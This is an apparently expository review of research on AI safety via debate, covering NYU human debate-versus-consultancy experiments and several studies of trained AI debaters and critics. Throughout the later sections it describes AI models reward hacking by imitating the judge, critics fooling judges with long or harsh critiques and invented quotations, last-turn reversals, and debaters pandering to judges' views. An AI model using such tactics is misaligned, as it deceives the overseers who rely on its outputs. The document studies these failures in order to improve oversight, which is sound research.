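The researchers did notice a difference between types of question. When one answer was plainly false, its defender had to take facts out of context or lie, and was at a strong disadvantage. When the question was about something like a story's mood, both answers were somewhat defensible. It is easier to expose a false statement about the plot than to expose a strained interpretation.

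Another explanation is that the judges could skim the story. If they learned more from it than from the arguments, they had little reason to rely on either writer. In the next study, judges could not read the source.

### The rules of the NYU debates

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let judges see the story. Their 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning. The researchers chose questions that most readers given 45 seconds got wrong but everyone given unlimited time got right, and left out questions that needed only a sentence or two of context.

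A debate went as follows:

1. The judge read the question and both answers, and gave each answer a probability.
2. The debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge gave new probabilities, which the debaters could see, and either ended the debate or continued it with comments and questions.
4. If the debate continued, one debater replied and then the other. The judge saw neither speech until both were finished, and then returned to step 3.

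Each speech could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation. The software highlighted these quotations in yellow, so the judge knew they matched the story word for word. This stopped liars from inventing evidence, but they could still choose which sentences to show. An average story had 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could reveal at most about 1.8% of it per round.

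Because the debaters wrote their openings simultaneously, the liar had to invent an account of the story without first seeing the honest one. As in the OpenAI rounds, neither debater could frame the question first. The debaters then took turns, because this made the argument easier to follow. Showing the judge both speeches together hid how long each had taken to write. Dishonest debaters often needed more time, and a judge who noticed a delay could have identified the liar without considering the arguments.

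Problems in pilot debates led to the rules that let the judge ask questions and control the debate's length. In some pilots, the judge said nothing and the debaters continued until both agreed to stop. Debaters couldn't tell whether they had refuted a point, and an opponent could bait them into arguing about it repeatedly. Judges were sometimes confused about something basic that nobody cleared up. Honest debaters often stopped too early because they overestimated how convincing their case was to someone who hadn't read the story.

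### What the scores reward

At the end of a debate, the judge scored

$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the probability they gave the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times they chose to continue. This is a proper scoring rule, like the one Barnes and Christiano proposed. A judge who stopped at once and said 50% scored −1. Giving an answer 99% cost almost nothing if it was correct, but scored −6.64 if it was wrong.

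Without the deduction of 0.05, a judge could have kept asking for quotations until the debaters had revealed most of the story. The experiment would no longer have tested whether debate helps someone who knows less than the debaters. The deduction was small enough that a judge who was 90% sure should have continued if another round was likely to make them 92% sure.

Debaters scored $\log_2$ of the probability the judge assigned to their answer, with no deduction for length. Under a length penalty, a debater who expected to lose would have wanted to lose quickly, perhaps by arguing badly on purpose. Stalling did not help a losing debater, because the judge could end the debate at any time.

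This score rewards a liar for creating doubt. A liar who raises the judge's probability for the wrong answer from 10% to 20% gains one point, as much as an honest debater gains by taking a judge from 50% to complete certainty. Someone who is clearly losing therefore still has a strong reason to make the story seem less clear than it is. (The scores counted only towards a leaderboard. The researchers paid judges by the hour, however well they scored.)

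### Debate compared with consultancy

For comparison, the researchers ran consultancies, in which a single expert defended the wrong answer half the time. The consultant could write 1,500 characters per round, with up to 500 characters of verified quotation, so the judge received as much text per round as in a debate.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Correct verdicts | 84% | 74% |
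| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Share of the story quoted | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 |

Debates were 68% as long as consultancies and more accurate, even though judges saw fewer quotations. Michael and colleagues suggested that a lone expert has to support everything with quotations because the judge has no other reason to believe it. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible if the opponent can't refute it.

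The difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and barely remained so when the researchers allowed for differences between judges (p = 0.0487). They didn't assign sessions to the two conditions at random. Debates began in February 2023 and consultancies in June, and the participants changed in between.

The judges' scores were less impressive than their accuracy. In consultancies, judges scored worse on average than they would have by answering 50% at the start and stopping. They were right about three quarters of the time, but lost heavily when they were confident and wrong. In debates, they scored only slightly better than that 50% baseline. Even judges who were at least 95% confident after a debate were wrong 12% of the time.

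The researchers also tried GPT-4 as the expert, with human judges, who were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 was a poor liar as a consultant, and judges reached the right answer more often when it defended the wrong one (87%) than when it was honest (74%). Human consultants were much better at lying and deceived the judge in 40% of the sessions in which they defended the wrong answer.

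### How a lone liar hides evidence

In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The researchers used one question in both a debate and a consultancy, and the comparison shows how this happens.

In the story, a Soviet spy called Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cuban agents. The judge must decide whether Pashkov wants the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans or to serve as scapegoats for his own plans. The right answer is scapegoats, because Pashkov steals an invoice from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car, and they get arrested.

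The consultant defended the wrong answer and repeatedly cited a line in which Pashkov tells the Cubans that he favours "any disturbance close to the United States". When the judge asked for the best evidence for the other answer, the consultant mentioned the arrest but called it a "tough sell". The consultant had copied out the sentence in which Pashkov pockets the invoice, but never mentioned that he left it in the car. After 11 rounds, the judge suspected that the consultant was hiding something but still gave the wrong answer a 60% probability.

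In the debate, the dishonest debater used the same line about a disturbance, and after the first round the judge gave the wrong answer a 70% probability. In the third round, the honest debater quoted the sentence in which Pashkov drops the invoice on the car's front seat, and the judge became 99% sure of the right answer. The dishonest debater could choose what to quote but could not stop the honest debater from quoting that sentence.

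A careful judge can sometimes catch a dishonest consultant with no opposing debater. In another consultancy, the question was about the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person whose body doctors have adapted to another planet. The consultant argued that it was superhuman powers, but the right answer was efficient labour and a shorter prison sentence.

Every verified quotation came with numbers showing its position in the story, and the judge used them to find gaps between the passages the consultant had chosen. When the judge asked for one of the missing passages, the consultant quoted the beginning and the end but skipped seven words in the middle, "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". The judge noticed and demanded the rest. The judge's confidence in the right answer rose from 60% to 90%, but the session had taken nine rounds, and Michael and colleagues called this outcome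 atypical.

Participants also taught each other such methods in regular feedback sessions. Judges learned to ask for passages by number, or even at random. They also learned to tell the consultant their own version of the story, because the consultant might contradict themselves while trying to disprove it. Dishonest consultants learned that pretending to cooperate could work better than denying that any contrary evidence existed.

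### How liars won debates

An opponent can supply what a liar leaves out, but liars still won 16% of the debates. Michael and colleagues read every debate that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled what had gone wrong, often with more than one label:

- In 46% of these debates, the honest debater failed to present important evidence when it was needed.
- In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater.
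- In 33%, the judge stopped too early, either after one round (25%) or immediately after changing their mind (8%).
- In 29%, the liar appealed to a mistaken intuition the judge already had.
- In 21%, a debater did not respond to the other side's argument.

The percentages fit a total of 24 debates, so 46% would be 11 and 33% would be eight. These are useful examples of how liars can win, but too few to show which tactic is most effective.

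In the opening scene of one story, a man called Robert has just killed someone. One judge who stopped after the first round had to decide whether Robert felt torn about the killing or had become completely cold. The honest debater quoted a line from the scene about a tear on Robert's cheek. The liar quoted a later passage in which Robert calls himself a being of logic and says he does not comprehend hate, fear, joy or love.

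The dishonest debater had assembled the quoted passage from five verified fragments and inserted a word of their own between two of them. Every highlighted word came from the story, but the judge could not tell what had been left out between the fragments. The judge also criticised the honest debater for relying on the early part of the story, although the question was about the opening scene. Neither debater got a chance to reply, and the judge assigned a 70% probability to the wrong answer.

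Honest debaters could also lose by saying something false. In a debate about whether an officer called Perat trusted a woman called Evelyn, the honest debater quoted a sentence saying he accepted her "at her own face value", but then claimed that someone else had fired Evelyn's shot. The liar quoted passages placing her at the scene, and the debate shifted from Perat's trust to who had held the gun. The judge ended 99% sure of the wrong answer. Another honest debater read a story too quickly and said that some emeralds were on Jupiter when they were on Mars. The liar quoted the correct location, and the judge decided the debate largely on that mistake.

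These cases show a danger in telling judges to rule against anyone they catch in a lie. The 2018 proposal and the OpenAI experiments assumed an honest player who doesn't make such mistakes. Michael and colleagues knew their honest debaters would make them, so they asked judges only which answer the question's author had marked as correct. Even so, the judges usually voted against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie. A liar can exploit this by searching the opponent's speeches for any false detail, however irrelevant, and quoting the story to disprove it.

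Some of the failures look easy to prevent. The researchers suggested requiring another round after the first and after any change of mind. But even if this had reversed all eight premature verdicts, accuracy would have risen only to about 90%. They also expected the 46% to shrink as debaters became more skilled, but acknowledged that liars would improve too.

### Why the OpenAI debates failed and these mostly worked

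Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments a significant problem. They labelled only about one of the wrongly decided debates as confusing. Their debates used free text, without recursion or cross-examination, so they had few of the protections the OpenAI team had thought necessary.

The type of question explains much of the difference. When both debaters have read the same short story, the honest debater can usually find a passage that contradicts the liar, and the judge can understand it without training. On average, the judges needed to see only 3.5% of the story. The physics debaters had no such text to point to.

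A verified quotation also gives the argument an endpoint that both sides must agree on, unlike the shifting claims about the iceberg's displacement. A dishonest debater can still misinterpret a quoted sentence but can't change its wording.

Letting judges ask questions probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's free-text debates failed even though judges could ask questions. It's also unclear whether longer debates explain why the NYU result differed from those of the two studies by Parrish and colleagues. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used trained AI debaters, judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two.

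The NYU studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared quotations plus arguments with quotations alone. Michael and colleagues compared two experts with one, and did not test judges who saw only the quotations. Debate may therefore beat consultancy mainly because the second expert supplies quotations that a lone liar would hide, with the arguments adding little.

The weakest part of the evidence is the quality of the lying. The NYU debaters were skilled, but they were trying to do well on a leaderboard, over many stories and in both roles, while the OpenAI team was trying to break the rules. In one debate, a liar with a weak case wrote, "judge have you considered voting for me because it would make me happy". Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their dishonest debaters may have missed stronger strategies or given up too easily. The transcripts can't settle this,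 because a reader would have to think of a better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it.

Both sets of results can therefore be right. Debate between people can help a judge when short, checkable evidence exists and the dishonest debaters are only fairly skilled. It can fail when the evidence is a long chain of reasoning and the dishonest debaters keep searching for a weakness.

### How accurate judges need to be

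The NYU debates fell short of the OpenAI team's standard of more than 90% correct verdicts. Barnes was still recommending a similarly strict standard in 2025. Michael and colleagues instead counted debate as a success because it beat consultancy.

Some errors have nothing to do with debate, which is one argument for using a baseline. In one NYU debate, both answers were wrong. The question asked for the specialties of two doctors, which the story gives as medicine and surgery, but the choices were "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". The debaters could only argue about what the question writer had been thinking. Michael and colleagues used the debaters' ratings of the questions to estimate that even an expert would be right only about 92.5% of the time. Compared with that, the judges' 84% accuracy looks fairly good.

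Weak judges also lower the average. The better half of the judges were right in at least 90% of their debates, and the top two made no mistakes in 36 debates. This suggests training could help, although luck may make the best judges look better than they are.

Even if debate beats consultancy by a wide margin on average, it could still allow a rare lie that no judge can detect, and a system trained to win would learn to use it. If judges are expected to be right almost always, researchers have to explain every loss by the honest debater, which makes them more likely to notice such a lie. Holding judges to that standard requires better questions than QuALITY provides.

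A gain over a baseline also means little if the baseline is poor. In consultancy, the judge hears from only one person, who argues for the wrong answer half the time with nobody to contradict them. Higher accuracy in debate than in consultancy shows that an opponent is useful, but not that the verdicts are reliable enough to train on.

### Debates with no text to quote

A more recent experiment shows how much the two standards can differ. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate could correct what people already believed about unfamiliar science and technology, such as "mirror life". Their experiments had 507 human participants. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, and had no hidden source text or verified quotations.

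Participants first chose between a true and a false statement. In the main debate condition, they then read three short turns from each debater and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%.

Guessing between two options gives 50%, so the participants in the debate condition started below chance. The researchers had arranged for about half of the participants in each condition to hold a false general belief about the topic, and wrote the false statements to fit that belief. The debates could therefore correct misconceptions that participants already held, whereas the NYU judges had none about stories they had never read.

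The final accuracy was not much better than guessing. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers from 92 people the first time and 53 the second. If 92 people guessed, they would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The comparison with consultancy is also uneven, because that group started ten points higher. If everyone had ignored what they read and guessed the second time, the debate group's accuracy would be expected to rise by almost nine points and the consultancy group's to fall slightly.

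When Carro and colleagues combined the answers of several people by voting, giving more weight to confident voters, accuracy after the debates reached 65.3%, the highest for any of the human protocols. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

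## Whether trained AI debaters find the same weaknesses

A human debater might take part in a few dozen debates and try whatever tactics come to mind. An AI debater trained by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, tries tactics in many more debates. When Wells and colleagues trained language models to debate mathematics problems in 2026, each training step used 512 debates, so a 100-step run used 51,200.

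Suppose some habit wins one extra debate in every hundred. Over 40 debates, luck alone typically shifts a debater's win rate by about 8 percentage points, so a person would not notice the habit's effect. Over 51,200 debates, luck typically shifts the win rate by only about 0.2 points, so training can pick up the habit.

Telling the debaters to behave well makes little difference. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a critic to comment on solutions to mathematics problems. They told it either to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, or to present the strongest evidence against the solution. The critic received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, and under both sets of instructions it ended up nitpicking and rarely conceding anything. They also told the model that wrote the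 solutions to give wrong answers. Training overrode this instruction too, and accuracy peaked at about the usual level, presumably because solving the problem was the easier way to win.

### A reward for being less dishonest

Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that one debater was perfectly honest, but early in training, both debaters may say false things. The researchers worried that a judge who reliably prefers only complete honesty would give such debaters no reason to become somewhat more honest.

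Suppose each debater makes 20 statements. The judge always prefers a debater whose statements are all true to one who has said something false, and otherwise tosses a coin. Going from 50% true statements to 60% raises a debater's chance of winning by about 1 in 56,000, while going from 90% to 100% raises it by 44 percentage points. Almost all of the reward comes as a debater nears 100%, so a system that starts far from complete honesty may never reach it.

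A reader of the 2020 report replied that judges could supply the missing signal by ending a debate when someone gets caught in a lie. The debater who lies more blatantly will usually get caught first. If one debater gets caught in 20% of rounds and the other in 10%, and a coin flip decides the debate when both get caught in the same round, the debater who gets caught less often wins about 68% of the time. The reader added that this depends on how much judges reward debaters for being right about irrelevant points.

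The reply seems right, but training rewards debaters for getting caught less often. They can achieve that by lying less or by telling lies that are harder to expose, such as obfuscated arguments.

Kenton and colleagues made their reward more gradual in a simpler way. They asked the judge for eight separate verdicts on each solution and used the share of favourable ones as the score, so six favourable verdicts gave a score of 0.75. A partial improvement can then raise the score if it makes the judge more likely to accept the solution.

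### Debate compared with a single judge's reward

The DeepMind experiment tested whether a critic makes it harder to fool a judge. Alice, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved problems similar to those in AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The researchers compared three sources of reward:

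- **A single judge.** The judge read Alice's solution and decided whether the final answer was right. This is RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback.
- **Debate.** Bob, who used the same model as Alice, wrote a critique before the judge decided. He earned whatever share of the verdicts Alice lost.
- **The answer key.** A program compared Alice's final answer with the correct one. In the other two conditions, the researchers used the key only to measure accuracy.

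On problems Alice had not trained on, her accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the single judge, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate improved on the single judge by only about two points, 45% of the improvement with the answer key.

With the single judge, Alice's reward kept rising after her accuracy peaked and began to fall, a pattern researchers call reward hacking. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained comments that imitated the judge or a critic, and by the 60% mark nearly all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training, so a method that stays accurate is more useful to them than one whose accuracy peaks briefly.

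The imitation resembles the evasion in the free-text human debates, because Alice found a way to win without defending her answer. Bob's critique made this less effective by directing the judge back to the solution.

Bob learned to raise ambiguities in the problem's wording, such as whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. This sometimes won Bob part of the vote but rarely a majority. The OpenAI team had appointed a question-definer to settle such points, but the DeepMind debates had none.

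The two teams also defined success differently. In the human experiments, a protocol worked if the judge picked the honest debater. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say developers would keep only Alice's first answer after training and discard the rest of the debate. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They would consider the protocol to be working if Alice's answers were right, even if Bob lied.

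### Critics who fool the judge

Bob's freedom to lie causes trouble when his lies persuade the judge too often. In early DeepMind trials with no word limit, his critiques grew much longer, the judge sided with him on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Bob was exploiting the judge's preference for long texts, which is a form of judge hacking. Limiting critiques to 50–150 words kept the game balanced but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Human debaters faced a similar problem when they had to fit a physics argument into 250 characters.

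Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Bob began to bluff by inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accusing her of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply raised her accuracy nearly to the level she had reached with the stronger judge and no reply. But her replies were full of capital letters and accusations against Bob.

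Software like that used in the NYU debates could stop Bob from inventing quotations by checking them against Alice's solution. He could still quote selectively, but the judge can compare his quotations with the whole solution.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues, who found that accuracy and judge hacking rose together. In that July 2026 experiment, two copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, debated problems from MATH, a standard collection. One of the judges was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training. With the small judge, it ended up between that of a model trained only on the judge's opinion and that of a model trained on the answer key. Meanwhile, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotional language.

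In the longer version of the debate, the critic learned to call the solution correct at first, then denounce it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The simultaneous rounds of 2019 were partly meant to prevent this kind of last-speaker advantage. Wells and colleagues suggested simultaneous final statements and a penalty for spurious criticism as possible remedies.

Accuracy could rise under such a poor judge because training depends on differences in reward. If the critic gets the judge to reject 95% of wrong solutions and 85% of right ones, the proposer will usually lose, but right answers will still receive three times as much reward as wrong ones. A judge can therefore reject most correct answers and still train the proposer to give more of them. However, the critic may keep improving until the difference in reward disappears, as may have happened in DeepMind's trials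 without a word limit.

Wells and colleagues' published curves come from one run of each protocol, and the researchers limited each model output to 768 tokens (pieces of words). Kenton and colleagues think this was because the model could already solve most of the problems. The DeepMind problems left more room for improvement, so that experiment is the better test of whether debate helps a model learn.

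People can fall for similar tactics. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI-written debate about a detective story and choose the culprit. In most debates, one side used longer speeches, jargon or logical fallacies, or tried to anchor the reader to information they had seen early on. These tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right, by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Longer speeches had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but none of the four effects was statistically significant on its own.

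Liu and colleagues had first tested the debates on six AI models and kept only those in which the tactic changed at least one model's verdict in the intended direction, so the result can't show how often such tactics work in general. Still, it means developers can't assume that tricks discovered against a model judge will fail against a person.

### More rounds and stronger critics

Training debaters is expensive, so in 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated it with a method called best-of-N. A model writes many answers to the same problem, and the experimenters select those the judge rates highest. Selecting from more answers more strongly favors whatever the judge prefers, much as longer training would. Suppose each answer has a 5% chance of containing a mistake that makes the judge prefer it to any correct answer. The highest-rated of 20 answers then has a 64% chance of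 containing such a mistake.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. Each problem took about 52,500 calls to the model and cost about $500. The main experiments used a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B, as the judge and covered 28 problems from three collections: programming tasks, mathematical proofs in the formal language Lean, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles with coloured grids.

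Without a critic, selecting by the judge's rating improved accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming tasks, accuracy fell as the ratings rose. Adding a critique reduced this judge hacking on both the programming tasks and the Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on the programming tasks and grid puzzles but reduced it on the Lean proofs. Claude also did better on the Lean proofs when it used the extra text to think about its own solution instead of debating it.

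Arcadia then also selected the critiques, choosing those that did the most damage to each solution. This made no measurable difference to the solutions' accuracy compared with using an ordinary critique. If this also holds in training, most of the benefit comes from having a critic at all rather than from having one that keeps improving. That would be awkward for advocates of debate, whose case has always relied on an opponent who searches hard for the weakest point.

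DeepMind's results suggest otherwise. In preliminary trials, critics that weren't trained alongside Alice gave results no better than the single judge's, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that training both players together was essential. The methods may explain the difference. Best-of-N treats each problem separately, so Alice can't learn a trick on one problem and use it on the next. In the DeepMind experiment, she learned such a trick, imitating the judge in almost every solution. Arcadia also suggests that a stronger critic may become useful only once the proposer has learned to beat the ordinary one.

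The researchers turned off Claude's private reasoning to save money. As a result, Claude often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws in its critiques before finding a real one, and by then the judge could be too suspicious to believe the real one. Honest debaters in the NYU experiment lost in a similar way when a careless mistake made the judge distrust their good evidence.

### Which judges a critic can help

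In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked when a critic improves a weaker judge's verdicts. They didn't train any models. In each pairing, a strong model proposed an answer, a second copy of that model acted as critic and agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its answer without a critic. The last column shows the critic's effect on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong answers.

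| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems the judge can solve alone | Effect of the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 |

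The two small effects could easily be chance. The judge's own ability to solve the problems doesn't explain the pattern, since Gemini 3 Flash solved the fewest and still benefited. According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says instead of taking it on trust. Neither condition held in the two pairings that did not benefit. The threshold is therefore partly a gap in ability between critic and judge, but five pairings are too few to establish it firmly.

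The human experiments easily met the first condition because the honest debater knew which answer was right. The second is not met when an argument is obfuscated, because the honest debater cannot give the judge a particular step to check.

Kenton and colleagues separated these two abilities by training Bob with the answer key. He learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately when that was his whole task, but he improved only slowly when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. So even in mathematics, a critic can know the truth and still have trouble getting a judge to accept it. The researchers suspected that the judge was too hard to sway or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from.

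Elasky and colleagues also found that speeches after the critic's opening made no difference. In Arcadia's experiments, rebuttals helped on two kinds of task, and in DeepMind's they helped only the weakened judge. A second round may be useful mainly when the first leaves the judge confused or misled.

In the study by Carro and colleagues, the kind of debate that improved people's accuracy had mixed effects on model judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = .044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = .068). The models began with far more correct answers than the people did, which left more answers that a persuasive false argument could overturn and fewer that a true one could correct. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people are better judges.

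### Debaters who don't believe their side

Earlier attempts to train AI debaters assigned them sides, as the human experiments had. Anthropic in 2023 and the 2024 self-play study both trained models on QuALITY questions and made them defend the wrong answer half the time. In the 2026 training experiments, the proposer chose its own answer, but the critic was always rewarded for attacking it.

Models may argue unconvincingly when assigned a false answer to defend. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models for their views on 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas. They kept the 145 questions on which each model's view stayed the same when the wording changed. The models then debated both sides of each question, with another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. All four were more persuasive when they defended the view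 they had expressed earlier.

If this also holds for factual questions, experiments with assigned sides make honesty look stronger than it is. The honest debater argues for something it believes, while its opponent must argue against its own belief. A sincerely mistaken model would not have this handicap. A model could also lose the handicap in training, where it would have thousands of debates to practise arguing for things it believes are false.

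However, the debaters may have won more often with their own views because the judge, Haiku, shared most of those views, not because they argued better for them. When both debaters wrote simultaneously, Haiku chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, whichever models were debating. Carro and colleagues took this as a sign that Haiku's own opinions played a large part. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being given the debaters' beliefs, it rated the arguments that debaters made against their own beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

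Debaters who can choose a side may not defend what they believe. When the researchers described a judge who held the opposite view, the models often chose to defend the judge's view instead of their own. A debater trained to win might likewise answer a factual question with what the judge already expects. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker also had a significant advantage in five of the six pairings, which supports the OpenAI team's decision to have both sides write at once.

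### What the AI experiments leave out

Kenton, Wells, Arcadia and Elasky all ran their experiments on mathematics, programming or logic puzzles, so that a program could check the answers. These tasks are closer to the formal problems the OpenAI team avoided than to the physics puzzles it used. Kenton and colleagues warn that when a question has no clear answer, judges may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery or a plausible falsehood.

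None of these four experiments used recursion or cross-examination. The judge read the whole exchange and ruled on the answer, so debaters couldn't send the debate in circles or change the meaning of a sub-claim between rounds, and the results say nothing about whether the rules against these tactics work. Questioning a saved copy would be much easier with models than it was with people, but nobody tried it. (Guan and Hou's test of prover-estimator debate did split claims into smaller ones, but the players learned very little.)

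Ruling only on the final answer also gives the judge more work. If Bob shows that a step in Alice's solution is wrong, her answer may still be right, and the judge may have to solve the problem to find out. Under the OpenAI rules, the judge only had to settle the disputed step. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their version loses some of debate's theoretical advantage.

No one planted obfuscated arguments in these experiments or checked whether the proposers had learned to write them. A solution to a competition problem is usually short enough for a capable critic to check step by step, so it would be hard to hide flaws in one. The judge could also see the full problem and solution, so we can learn little from these experiments about selective evidence of the kind found in the NYU debates.

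Most of the judges were models, often from the same family as the debaters. People supervising a system that knows far more than they do might make different mistakes from these judges. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect models to do most of the judging, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, too much for people to read during training. In their plan, people would write the rules, audit the results and revise the protocol when they found a problem.
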